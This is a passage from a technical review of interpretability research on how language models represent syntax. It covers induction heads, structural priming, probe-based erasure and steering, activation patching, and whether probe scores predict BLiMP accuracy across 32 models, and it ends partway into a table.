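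Saanum and colleagues then gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model an English text that mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The text ends with the writer saying that, after seeing the Alamo, they realized "how much I liked San". At this final "San", an adaptive induction head, 19-3, attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head, 2-3, attended about equally to both. The pattern held on average over 32 prompts, made from 16 texts with the two alternatives in both orders.

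These prompts show that adaptive heads can favor the right word in English, but not that they do so through the circuit found in the artificial sequences. That circuit matches the tokens before the current token with the tokens before its earlier occurrences. In the San Antonio prompt, the model has to connect the cue, the Alamo, with the city. Other prompts require more inference, such as one in which the writer wants to read fiction and has to choose between Stephen Hawking and Stephen King. An earlier part of the model may have already computed the answer, so the head may only retrieve the word. Saanum and colleagues measured attention on these prompts but did not disable any heads.

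The researchers generated the sequences hierarchically, but a model could predict them without representing a hierarchy. A program could find the longest earlier passage identical to the most recent tokens and copy whatever came next. With a large enough window, it would predict most of the third-order sequences correctly. This method would not help with the syntax of "The mouse that the cat chases moves" unless the text had already included nearly the same sentence.

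Syntactic relations can hold between words that have never occurred together, and any number of words can separate them. The chunks in the experiment have a fixed length and recur exactly, while a phrase like "the mouse that the cat chases" may occur only once in a text. A model's success on nested repetition is therefore not evidence that it builds a syntax tree.

The experiment is still relevant to agreement because it shows that an attention head can use information from earlier heads to choose among several candidates. In "The mouse by the cats", a head at "cats" that retrieves the subject's number has to select "mouse" over the nearer noun. Earlier heads would have to mark "mouse" as the subject, and the experiments on repeated chunks did not test for such marks.

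### Syntactic heads and induction heads during training

Aoyama and Wilcox tracked when induction heads and the heads that follow dependency links emerged in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In a two-layer GPT-2, both emerged suddenly by about 64 million training tokens. In the larger Pythia models, syntactic attention rose at around 512 million tokens and BLiMP scores improved immediately afterward, while induction heads emerged between 1 and 2 billion. Grammatical ability in Pythia therefore began to improve before the induction heads had formed, although one might expect the two kinds of head to develop together if induction heads contributed to grammar.

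Induction heads and syntactic heads may form at close to the same time in GPT-2 for reasons that have little to do with either kind of head. Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size (the number of text segments per training update) and segment length predict when induction heads form, and that model size makes no difference. Aoyama and Wilcox had seen a similar effect of batch size on syntactic attention. Both kinds of head could therefore depend on the amount of training without depending on each other.

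Aoyama and Wilcox also disabled each head in turn, but to study human reading rather than grammar. They measured how well a model's surprisal at each word predicts the time people spend on it. This fit improves early in training and then often gets worse, and they wanted to know whether the newly formed heads were responsible.

In Pythia-70M after 2 billion tokens, removing heads with higher prefix-matching scores tended to improve the fit to one set of reading times more, with a correlation of 0.7. However, this was one of 200 correlations, across five models, five stages of training, four sets of reading data and two kinds of head. More than half of the model checkpoints had no significant correlations, and none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In GPT-2, removing syntactic heads tended to improve the fit and removing induction heads tended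 to worsen it, while in Pythia it was generally the other way round.

In a second experiment, more relevant to grammar, Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty on one kind of attention. Penalizing attention between syntactically linked words lowered BLiMP scores, as it had in BERT. Penalizing the attention pattern of induction heads kept prefix-matching scores near zero and reduced in-context learning. They report BLiMP scores only for the first penalty. BLiMP scores for the second would show whether induction heads contribute to grammar. A large effect would be surprising, because BLiMP's short, separate sentences contain little repetition for the heads to use.

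### Structural priming

People are more likely to use a sentence structure they have just encountered, an effect known as structural priming. After "The girl gave the boy the ball", for example, a speaker is more likely to say "A king sent his knight a horse" than "A king sent a horse to his knight". The first two sentences have the same structure but no words in common. Structural priming is therefore a natural place to look for a link between induction and syntax, because the repeated item can be a structure instead of a word.

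Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, measured priming in GPT-2-large and several models with 7 billion parameters. Their measure compares the probability of a target sentence T after a prime P with the same structure, X, and after one with the alternative structure, Y:

PE(X) = log P(T_X | P_X) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

A positive value means the matching prime makes the target more likely. When the prime and target shared no words, the effect was often positive for one structure and negative for the other. Only 26% to 38% of items showed priming in both directions. Part of this imbalance comes from the measure. The two versions of a target begin with the same words, so any effect on those words counts for one structure and against the other.

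Shared words made priming stronger and more balanced. Even a shared preposition such as "to" had a strong effect, whereas priming in people does not depend on repeated function words. Shared nouns gave an additional boost only at the repeated nouns themselves, as one would expect from ordinary token induction. A shared verb also raised the probability of the nouns that followed, even though those nouns were new. The verb seems to have made the models more likely to predict a recipient or an object in a particular place, which goes beyond copying a token.

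Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, found priming in the sentences models write. They had seven models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters complete openings such as "The student sent the". Every model used each structure more often after a prime with that structure than after an unrelated sentence or no prime, even when the prime and the opening had little in common. The primed completions also repeated more words from the prime than the others did, so structural and lexical repetition tend to occur together.

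Priming without shared words cannot come from a basic induction head, but it is not necessarily evidence of hierarchy. A model could repeat a sequence of word classes, such as verb–noun–noun, without representing how the words depend on one another. Pucci and colleagues argue against this explanation because about 70% of the completions were longer and more complex than the prime, but a longer sentence can still contain the same short sequence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also concludes that what models repeat may include some hierarchical structure as well as word order.

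None of these three studies traces priming to particular attention heads, and Pucci and colleagues leave the mechanism to future interpretability research. A first test would be to disable the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and measure priming again, with and without shared words. If only the boost from shared words disappeared, token induction would explain that boost, and other components would have to produce the remaining structural priming. If priming without shared words disappeared too, researchers could swap the nouns or lengthen the phrases between them to see whether the heads were matching grammatical roles or only the order of word classes.

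## Changing the model's activations to test what it uses

Researchers can test whether a model uses a structure they have found in it by disabling attention heads, as in the experiments on induction. They can also erase the information that a probe reads, edit a hidden state until the probe reads a different parse, or replace some activations with the corresponding ones from another sentence. They then run the remaining layers as usual and compare the model's output with its normal output. A large change is much better evidence of use than a probe score, although it is often unclear exactly what the intervention changed.

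### Erasing what a probe reads

Suppose that a linear classifier can tell from the hidden state at "cat" that the subject of "The mouse by the cat" is singular. If the model uses this information to choose "moves", erasing it should make "move" more likely. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) developed this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing*. If *w* is the direction along which the classifier separates singular from plural, scaled to length 1, the edited hidden state is

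*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*) *w*

The original classifier can no longer predict the number, but a new one may be able to using another direction. The researchers therefore train a classifier on the edited states, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. They then pass the edited states through the remaining layers and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Removing many directions does some damage whatever those directions encode, so the researchers also remove equally many random directions as a control.

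Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT's activations made its predictions much worse, while erasing information about phrase boundaries had hardly any effect, although a probe could decode both. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure. This was early evidence that probe accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on a property.

Erasing a direction can also remove more than the intended property. Suppose the direction for grammatical number and the direction for whether a noun is a living thing have a cosine of 0.6. Erasing the number direction then leaves the other with 80% of its length, since √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If the model's predictions get worse, the lost information about living things could be part of the reason. Erasing tree structure would likewise damage the model's information about word order, because tree distance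 and word order shared some dimensions in Limisiewicz and Mareček's joint probe.

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) erased a subspace that encodes a tree, though the tree was part of a task, not the syntax of a sentence. Their prompts contained a drawing of a binary tree with three or seven numbered nodes. The model had to write out the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes with a stop at a third. The researchers trained one linear probe to recover the distance between two nodes and another to recover a node's depth, using the hidden states at the node numbers in the model's answer.

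Before training the probes, Dawes and colleagues reduced the hidden states to their first 10 principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. The distance probe used five dimensions of this reduced space and the depth probe used one. They ran the main test on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family, which solved 88.5% of the problems. They then had the model retry problems it had solved, while erasing all six dimensions at layer 31 throughout its response.

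They compared this with erasing a random six-dimensional subspace, the first six principal components of the model's whole chain of reasoning, and the first six principal components of the hidden states at the node numbers. Erasing the probes' subspace lowered accuracy about as much as erasing the principal components of the chain of reasoning. Erasing those of the node states lowered it even more.

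This last comparison weakens the case that the model relies on the tree in particular. The probes' subspace lies within the first 10 components of the node states, so it must share at least two dimensions with the first six. Those components presumably encode a lot besides position in the tree, including the node's number, and a model that loses the node numbers cannot write the path. A random subspace of the full space, which has thousands of dimensions, is too weak a control because it would capture little information of any kind. A random six-dimensional subspace of the same 10 components would be a fairer control.

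When the researchers kept 50 components instead of 10, the probes became more accurate, but erasing the information they used changed the model's output less. The additional directions were evidently more useful to the probes than to the model.

The researchers then turned to two kinds of problem without a drawn tree to navigate. For school mathematics problems, another language model judged which steps of a solution depended on which earlier ones, and this gave a graph of the reasoning. The probes recovered it only weakly, with correlations of at most 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the reasoning model. The other test used questions about hierarchies from an existing benchmark. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that 14-billion-parameter models lost:

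| Task and model | Probe subspace erased (%) | Random subspace erased (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, reasoning model | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Mathematics, chat model | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Finding a common ancestor, reasoning model | 48.5 | 27.3 |

In the first row, the difference is about 10 answers out of 364. The third row shows a larger effect, but only among the 33 questions the model originally answered correctly. After the intervention, it got 16 of those wrong and 16 others right, so its overall accuracy stayed the same. Dawes and colleagues call the results outside the tree task exploratory and caution that an intervention's effects can come from correlated structure.

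Erasure can also miss information that a model uses. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and a later layer might use the same information in a nonlinear form. The result also depends on where in the model the erasure happens. In the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, erasing depth from the hidden states hardly changed accuracy, although depth helped to direct attention.

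### Moving a hidden state towards another parse

When researchers erase information from a model, they can predict only that it will do worse, which could happen for many reasons. They can make a more specific prediction if they move a hidden state towards another parse. The sentence "She knew the mouse and the cat ___ asleep" has two readings. If she knew that both animals were asleep, "cat" is joined to "mouse" and the missing word is "were". If she was acquainted with the mouse, and the cat was asleep, the missing word is "was". The tree distance between "mouse" and "cat" is 1 in the first reading and 3 in the second.

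A structural probe provides a way to move from one reading to the other. The gradient of its distance ‖B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² with respect to *h*ᵢ is 2BᵀB(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ). To bring "cat" closer to "mouse", researchers repeatedly take a small step against the gradient:

*h*_cat ← *h*_cat − 2η BᵀB(*h*_cat − *h*_mouse)

where η sets the size of the step. The matrix BᵀB confines the movement to the directions that the probe reads, so the rest of the hidden state stays the same. In practice, researchers adjust all the words at once until the probe's distances fit the new tree. If the model uses the same directions for syntax, it should now prefer "were".

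Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) introduced this method in *What if This Modified That?* In some of the BERT-based models they tested, predictions shifted towards words that fitted the new parse. Eisape and colleagues later used their probes for unfinished sentences in a similar way to steer how left-to-right models continued ambiguous openings. These results went further than the probe scores from the same period because they showed that changing the activations a probe reads can change the model's output.

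However, following the gradient may lead to a state that satisfies the probe but is unlike any the model would produce from an actual sentence. If the model then prefers "were", the later layers may have used the new parse, or reacted to an unfamiliar input in a way that happened to favour that word. Edits of the same size in random directions are a useful control, as are ambiguous sentences in which the same kind of edit should favour a different word.

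A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because the model could hold the parse in two parts of the hidden state. If the probe has learned to read only one of them, an edit based on that probe will change only that part, and later layers could still get the original parse from the other.

#### Features that are decodable but hard to steer

A simpler way to edit a hidden state is to add a steering vector, which is often the difference between two average hidden states. For example, to turn a past tense into an "-ing" form, researchers subtract the average hidden state of past-tense verbs from that of "-ing" forms, multiply the result by a chosen strength, and add it to the state at "jumped".

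Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that a feature can be easy to decode from a layer but hard to steer there. They trained probes on 25 models to identify inflections such as plural and past tense. In English, linear probes were about 90% to 100% accurate at every layer. Steering worked well in most models, but was less effective in the middle layers of models that strongly compress their hidden states.

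Hidden states in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia are compressed, with very few directions accounting for more than 90% of their variation. A few values in these layers are also extremely large, reaching about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. A steering vector calculated from such states may consist mostly of noise in those few dimensions, although Li and Subramani do not test this.

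They checked whether steering changed the classifier's answer, not whether it changed the words the model produced. The result therefore describes the geometry of the hidden states but doesn't show whether the models use inflection in those layers. Inflection is also a property of single words, so to learn about agreement, researchers would have to steer the subject's number at the position before the verb and check whether the model switched from "moves" to "move".

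#### Replacing hidden states with a formula

In newer models, the most ambitious attempt to edit sentence structure does not use a probe. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a formula that combines words with positions could stand in for a model's own hidden states. In "cats chase dogs", the words are "cats", "chase" and "dogs", and the positions are subject, verb and object. Each word *i* has a vector *f*ᵢ and its position has a vector *r*ᵢ. The formula for a hidden state is

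*h* ≈ W(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, a grid of every number in one vector multiplied by every number in the other. If the word vector is (1, 2) and the position vector is (3, 1), the grid has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Multiplying each word by its position gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" different results, whereas adding the word vectors alone would give the same result for both. The matrix W and the vector b convert the summed grids into a vector of the right size. The researchers learn all these quantities by fitting the formula to the model's real hidden states.

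They first applied the formula to the hidden state at the period in seven language models. A separately trained network could often reconstruct the whole preceding sentence from this state alone. For sentences with varied syntax, the formula worked clearly better when it used each word's place in the word order, counted from both ends, than when it used the word's path through the dependency tree. So the hidden state at the period seems to record word order more than syntax. Because a separate network did the reconstruction, the experiment does not show whether the language models use this information.

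To test what a model uses, McCoy and colleagues gave six tasks to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Three were syntactic: turning an active sentence into a passive one, past tense into present, and a statement into a question. The researchers replaced the input sentence's hidden states with the formula's output at every token and in all 25 layers. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

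The most successful version of the formula assumed that each token's state also contains all the earlier words, each tagged with its own syntactic position and the current token's. But on the language tasks, a version that used positions in the word order instead of syntactic ones did almost as well. A successful replacement shows only that the formula preserves everything the model needs for the task, and the formula may contain distinctions that the model's own states lack.

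We can learn more about syntax from the edits to individual parts of the formula. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. They counted an edit as successful if the model answered as though it had been given the second sentence. Moving a modifier this way succeeded in 98% of cases for adjectives, 96% for relative clauses and 89% for prepositional phrases. When a relative clause moved to a subject with a different grammatical number, the model also had to change the form of the verb inside the clause. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit, including some in arithmetic, logic and computer code, was 90%.

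An edit of this kind might simply move a word to a different place in the string. The researchers therefore compared pairs of edits such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

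Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but they start and end at different points in the tree. If only the place in the string mattered, either edit would work on either sentence. The following results are for the tense task:

| What contains the adjective before or after the move | Direction | Success with the matching edit (%) | Success with the other edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
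| Prepositional phrase | later in the sentence | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | earlier | 100, 100 | 3, 7 |
| Relative clause | later | 98, 100 | 4, 38 |
| Relative clause | earlier | 98, 100 | 39, 61 |

The two numbers in each cell give the results for the two sentences of a pair. With prepositional phrases, the edits hardly ever worked on the wrong sentence, so they must specify more than a place in the string. With relative clauses, the results for matched and mismatched edits differ less, and in the last row mismatched edits worked about half the time. Perhaps GPT-OSS encodes these positions partly by word order.

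These experiments provide less evidence about where the model uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues edited all the hidden states that their formula linked to the moved word, in every layer. After so many edits, the hidden states are close to those of the other sentence, so the model should respond as it would to that sentence. The success of the edits shows that the formula predicts these states well, but it doesn't show which of them the model needs.

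When the researchers edited only the states at the word itself, replacing one word with another worked nearly as well as in the full experiment, but moving a word to a different position worked much less often. Information about sentence structure seems to be spread over many tokens, so an intervention at a single token could easily miss it.

### Patching and ablating components

Activation patching avoids some of the problems with edited states, because it takes its replacements from a real sentence. To find out which heads carry the subject's number in "The mouse by the cats", researchers can run the model on "The mice by the cats" as well, and copy one head's output at "cats" from the second run into the first. If "move" then gains on "moves", that head carries information about number. In symbols, the effect of a component *z* is

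IE = *m*(*t* with *z* set to its value on *t*′) − *m*(*t*)

where *t* and *t*′ are the two sentences and *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers. The two sentences should differ only in the property of interest. If *t*′ were "The dogs by the cats", the patch could also carry over the meaning of "dogs".

The direction of the patch affects what researchers can conclude. If they copy a component's activations from a correct run into a corrupted one and the right answer returns, the component carries enough information to restore it. If they copy from the corrupted run into the correct one and the answer fails, the model was relying on that component. The two tests can give different results when several components carry the same information, since any one of them may be enough to restore the answer while none is necessary.

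Ablation removes a component's contribution without substituting one from another sentence. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero, but later layers may never normally receive a zero from it, and the resulting disruption can look like evidence that the component matters. Many researchers therefore use the component's average output over many sentences, which removes what is specific to the current sentence and keeps the signal in its usual range. With either method, the experiment should measure what the model writes, not probe distances, as in Chen and Chin's patches at the main verb.

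#### Separate components for hierarchical and linear rules

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, asked whether models use different components for rules based on hierarchy and rules based on position. They tested six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, in English, Italian and Japanese. Each language had three hierarchical grammars, which follow its normal syntax, and three artificial linear ones. These are some of the English rules:

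| Rule | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: active sentence | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Hierarchical: passive sentence | a chapter is read by a woman | a chapter is read by woman a |
| Linear: "doesn't" is the fifth word | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Linear: reversed word order | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |

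The models received ten labelled examples and then judged a new sentence. On the English hierarchical grammars, the largest model was 96% to 98% accurate, compared with 61% to 81% on the linear ones. The models were also significantly better at the hierarchical grammars in Italian, but not in Japanese.

To find the responsible components, the researchers considered each dimension of the output of every attention layer and feed-forward network, which they call a neuron. Patching so many neurons one at a time would take too long, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

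IE ≈ (gradient of *m* with respect to *z*) × (*z* on *t*′ − *z* on *t*)

If the gradient is 0.5 and the neuron's value changes from 1 to 3, the estimated effect is 1. Estimating the effect of every neuron takes only one run of the model on each sentence, plus one backward pass for the gradients. The estimates are usually very close to the true effects, though less so in the first and last layers.

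For each grammar, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the largest effects. Two hierarchical grammars shared significantly more of these neurons than a hierarchical and a linear grammar did. Two linear grammars shared few, so the models do not appear to have a general mechanism for linear rules.

They then pooled the neurons for the hierarchical grammars into one set and those for the linear grammars into another of the same size, and ablated each set by replacing its activations with their averages. If each set served only its own kind of grammar, ablating the hierarchical set should do more harm to hierarchical judgements, and ablating the linear set should do more harm to linear ones. The table shows the p-value for the difference between the two ablations:

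| Sentences | Hierarchical grammars | Linear grammars |
|---|---|---|
| English | < 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Italian | < 0.001 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| English with nonsense words | 0.004 | 0.41 |

As predicted, ablating the hierarchical set damaged hierarchical judgements more than ablating the linear set did, but the two ablations did not differ significantly in their effect on linear judgements. In English, ablating the hierarchical set also harmed linear judgements more than ablating random neurons did, so the neurons in that set are not specific to hierarchy. The expected pattern was clearest in Llama 3.1, Mistral and the larger Qwen model, and it was missing in Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model.

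For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the content words with invented ones, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle", and ablated the same sets of neurons they had found using real words. The ablation still affected hierarchical judgements, so the neurons do not depend on familiar words or on meaning.

It is less certain that they depend on hierarchy. In every English hierarchical grammar, the incorrect sentence is the correct one with its last two words swapped, so it always ends in "a" or "the". A model could reject all of these sentences by detecting the final article, without using a tree. This cue would also explain why the hierarchical grammars have so many neurons in common and why the effect persists with nonsense words, since those sentences keep their articles. The linear grammars share no such cue. A stronger test would use errors that depend on structure, as in "The mouse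 by the cats move".

#### Word order in translation

*Separating Syntax from Language* tests a narrower question, whether a model chooses the word order of a translation separately from its language. In one prompt, the model has to translate "I saw the green car" into French and has already written "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be the noun "voiture". In another, it has to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective "rode" comes next. The researchers copied the hidden state from one layer of the Dutch run into the French run and looked at which word became most likely. In Llama 3 8B, the answer depended on the layer:

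| Layer patched | Most likely next word | Taken from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| before 14 | voiture (French, car) | nothing |
| from 14 | verte (French, green) | word order |
| from 17 | groene (Dutch, green) | word order and language |
| from 19 | rode (Dutch, red) | word order, language and meaning |

Changing the activations at layer 14 makes the model write about a green car in French but with Dutch word order. The effect on word order peaked before the effect on language in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type. But the effect on word order alone was modest. For noun phrases, it raised the probability of words like "verte" by at most 0.09 on average in Llama 3, 0.10 in Aya Expanse and 0.02 in mGPT.

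The researchers then patched the heads in the critical layer one at a time. For each head, they divided the probability of a word after patching by the average of that probability across all the heads in the layer. One head stood out in each of Llama 3 (head 25 in layer 14) and Aya Expanse (head 0 in layer 15), with ratios of up to about 3 to 5. In mGPT, the two most influential heads reached only 1.44 and 1.27, and the stronger one also affected the language. A high ratio can still correspond to a small effect. If the average probability were 0.002, a ratio of 4 would mean a probability of only 0.008.

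To check that these heads handle word order rather than a particular language, the researchers replaced a head's output with its average for another target language. On French prompts, an average from Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, should change little, while one from German should make adjectives more likely. The results generally fitted this pattern, and German words did not become more likely, but the changes were small and the pattern was weaker in Aya Expanse.

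The head in Llama 3 thus influences syntax in the sense of word order, but may have nothing to do with hierarchy. To choose between "voiture" and "verte", a model only has to know whether a noun or an adjective comes next. The researchers also note that long-distance dependencies may rely on other mechanisms.

#### How much of the work happens outside attention

Researchers who trace only attention heads may miss much of the processing. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares the contributions of attention and feed-forward networks in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ten syntactic transformations, such as turning "The teacher graded the exams" into "The exams were graded by the teacher". The researchers set the output of each attention head and each feed-forward network to zero in turn and measured how far the probability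 of the correct next token fell.

Feed-forward networks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention heads for 35%. None of the transformations required any single head. The last third of the layers contributed 38%, slightly more than a proportional share. When Chen and colleagues converted each layer's hidden states directly into predictions, the correct token had almost no probability before layer 20.

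The feed-forward networks still depend on attention to bring the instruction and the tense of "graded" to the position where the model writes "were". A feed-forward network may then turn this information into the right verb form. Tracing heads can show how the information arrived but not how the model used it to produce "were".

The split between 65% and 35% is also less uneven than it looks. The feed-forward networks in Llama 3 8B contain about four fifths of the weights in each layer, so their share of the effect is smaller than their share of the weights. The experiment also zeroed an entire feed-forward network at a time but only one of the 32 heads in a layer. Zeroing a whole network is more likely to give later layers input unlike any they received in training, so some of the measured effect could be general damage that has little to do with syntax.

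Redundancy probably makes attention's share look too small. Suppose two heads both copy the subject's grammatical number to the position before the verb. Disabling either one changes nothing because the other still supplies the number, but disabling both could reduce agreement accuracy to chance. This study adds up the effects of individual ablations, so it misses such pairs, as well as the compensation by later components that Hu and colleagues describe.

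To detect redundancy, researchers can disable heads in groups. They can also patch one head's output from a correct run into a run where all the other heads are corrupted, and check whether the model predicts the right verb again. There are too many possible groups to test them all, which is one reason to start with heads already identified through attention patterns or attribution patching. A head that shows no effect alone or in any tested group could still matter in an untested group or in other sentences.

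## Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

Interventions test one model at a time, but researchers can also compare many models without changing any of them. If grammatical ability depends on how clearly a model encodes syntax trees, models with higher probe scores should do better on minimal pairs. Agarwal and colleagues tested this prediction on 32 open models and found almost no support for it.

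### Comparing 32 models

The 32 models have between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right, seven process the whole sentence at once, as BERT does, and four are versions of T5, which combines the two designs. Agarwal and colleagues trained a structural probe and a head-word probe on every layer of each model, using Penn Treebank sentences with Universal Dependencies trees from an automatic parser. They trained the orthogonal probe, which takes more compute, only on the layer where the structural probe did best.

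In most models, the scores peaked in the first half of the layers. The largest T5 model was unusual, with a low UUAS at most layers but more than 70% at layer 13. Because models differ, the researchers used each model's best layer instead of a fixed depth.

They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair and fitted a straight line, with each model as one data point:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

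| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS ten points higher would, on average, be 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the fitted line explains, reduced to correct for chance fit, so it can be negative. Structural probe scores explain about 5% of the variation, and head-word probe scores explain none.

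The average over all of BLiMP might hide a relation for particular kinds of grammar, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 13 phenomena and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. These are some of the results for the structural probe:

| Phenomenon | Slope | Corrected p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement ("The girls helped themselves", not "herself") | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
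| Subject–verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Filler-gap dependencies (as in "what she ate") | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 |
| Ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) | −0.421 | 0.106 | 0.181 |

Probe scores were significantly related to accuracy only for anaphor agreement. The orthogonal probe gave the same result (p = 0.002), but the head-word probe did not. Subject–verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies should depend heavily on the syntactic tree, yet none of the probes predicted accuracy on them. These uneven results fit the wider literature. Graichen and colleagues found that probe success varies less across phenomena than behaviour does.

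### The control probe and the one positive result

A model with better hidden states in general might score higher on both the probe and BLiMP, even if syntax played no special part. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe on a task unrelated to trees. The probe takes two words with the same detailed part of speech and predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which, like fastText vectors, are the same in every context. For "The mouse by the cat moves", the training would include the pair "mouse" and "cat" but not "mouse" and "moves".

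They checked that the probe discards context by applying it to 500 words, each in ten very different sentences. After the probe's transformation, the ten vectors for each word were almost identical.

The control probe nevertheless predicted accuracy on one BLiMP phenomenon, irregular forms (slope 0.287, p = 0.009, adjusted R² 0.299), which contrasts sentences like "The mouse ate the cheese" and "The mouse eaten the cheese". Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a single correlation between a probe and a phenomenon is not evidence that syntactic representations explain the behaviour, and that the result for anaphor agreement may be due to running many tests.

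This is a reason for caution, but it does not explain the result away. The control probe did not predict anaphor agreement (p = 1.0), and adding its score to the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged (0.168, p = 0.040). It is not very surprising that a probe for word information predicts accuracy on irregular forms, since choosing "ate" over "eaten" depends partly on knowing the individual verb.

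There are other reasons to doubt the anaphor result. The correction covered the 13 phenomena for each probe separately. Correcting across all three probes would raise the structural probe's p-value to just above 0.05, although the orthogonal probe's would stay well below it. The 32 models are also not independent, because they include four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, and models from the same family have similar designs and training data. Treating them as separate evidence makes the p-values too small. Most of BLiMP's anaphor pairs also contain only one noun the pronoun could plausibly refer to, so a model can get them right with little knowledge of the syntactic tree.

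A second version of the control probe, trained on the layers where the head-word probe did best, predicted overall BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.031), but the effect was tiny (slope 0.043). No syntactic probe predicted overall accuracy.

### Finding the right link and choosing the right sentence

UUAS counts every link in a sentence, but a minimal pair usually depends on only one or two. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at four difficult BLiMP test sets in which they could identify a critical link. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link joins "prints" to "aggravate", because a model that took "vase" as the subject would prefer "aggravates". In the two filler-gap sets, it joins the question word to its verb.

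They left out sentences where the annotation scheme has no such link. For example, in "The plays have alarmed", Universal Dependencies attaches "plays" to "alarmed", although "have" agrees with "plays". This left 236 and 345 pairs in the two agreement sets and 972 and 885 in the filler-gap sets.

For each pair, they checked whether the structural probe found the link and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

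A match rate of about 50% is hard to interpret without the two success rates, even if it looks like chance. Suppose the model gets 90% of the pairs right and the probe finds 50% of the links. The match rate is then 60% if every link the probe finds belongs to a pair the model gets right, and 40% if the model's errors all fall on sentences where the probe finds the link. With these success rates, the match rate must lie between 40% and 60%, however strongly the two are related. It would be more informative to compare the model's accuracy on sentences where the probe finds the link with its accuracy on the rest.

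Agarwal and colleagues tested whether each model's UUAS, a whole-sentence score, was significantly higher for the pairs the model got right than for those it got wrong. No model showed this difference in 41 of BLiMP's 67 test sets, and at least five models showed it in only eight. This suggests, more strongly than the match rate does, that the probe's errors and the model's errors are largely unrelated. But UUAS is a blunt measure here, because most of the links it counts are irrelevant to the contrast each pair tests.

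### What a missing correlation leaves open

The study shows probe scores are a poor way to rank models by grammatical ability, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether any particular model uses the structure a probe finds.

With only 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. The structural probe's overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and its slope has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.30. The data are therefore compatible with no relation, but also with accuracy rising by three points for every ten-point rise in UUAS.

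Probe scores can also fail to predict accuracy when either varies too little across models. Suppose that every model encoded the link between subject and verb equally well and relied on it to choose the verb. Their probe scores would be almost the same, so differences in accuracy would have to come from something else, such as how well each model knew the vocabulary. The correlation would be zero, although removing the link would make every model less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues note that the models' BLiMP accuracies vary too little for the head-word probe's scores to predict them. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the models use the information the probe finds, since more training could improve probe scores and grammar independently. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, and they present the study as a test of probing as a method, not of what causes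 a model's behaviour.

#### Information that does not reach the output

A probe reads one layer, while BLiMP measures the probabilities that come out at the end. A model may encode a relation and still give the wrong answer. Lu and colleagues compared the two directly on their sentences about who is to leave. Picking the nearest noun works for "John told Mary to leave" but not for "John promised Mary to leave". Each row below covers 24 items in three languages:

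| Model and task | Verb type | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
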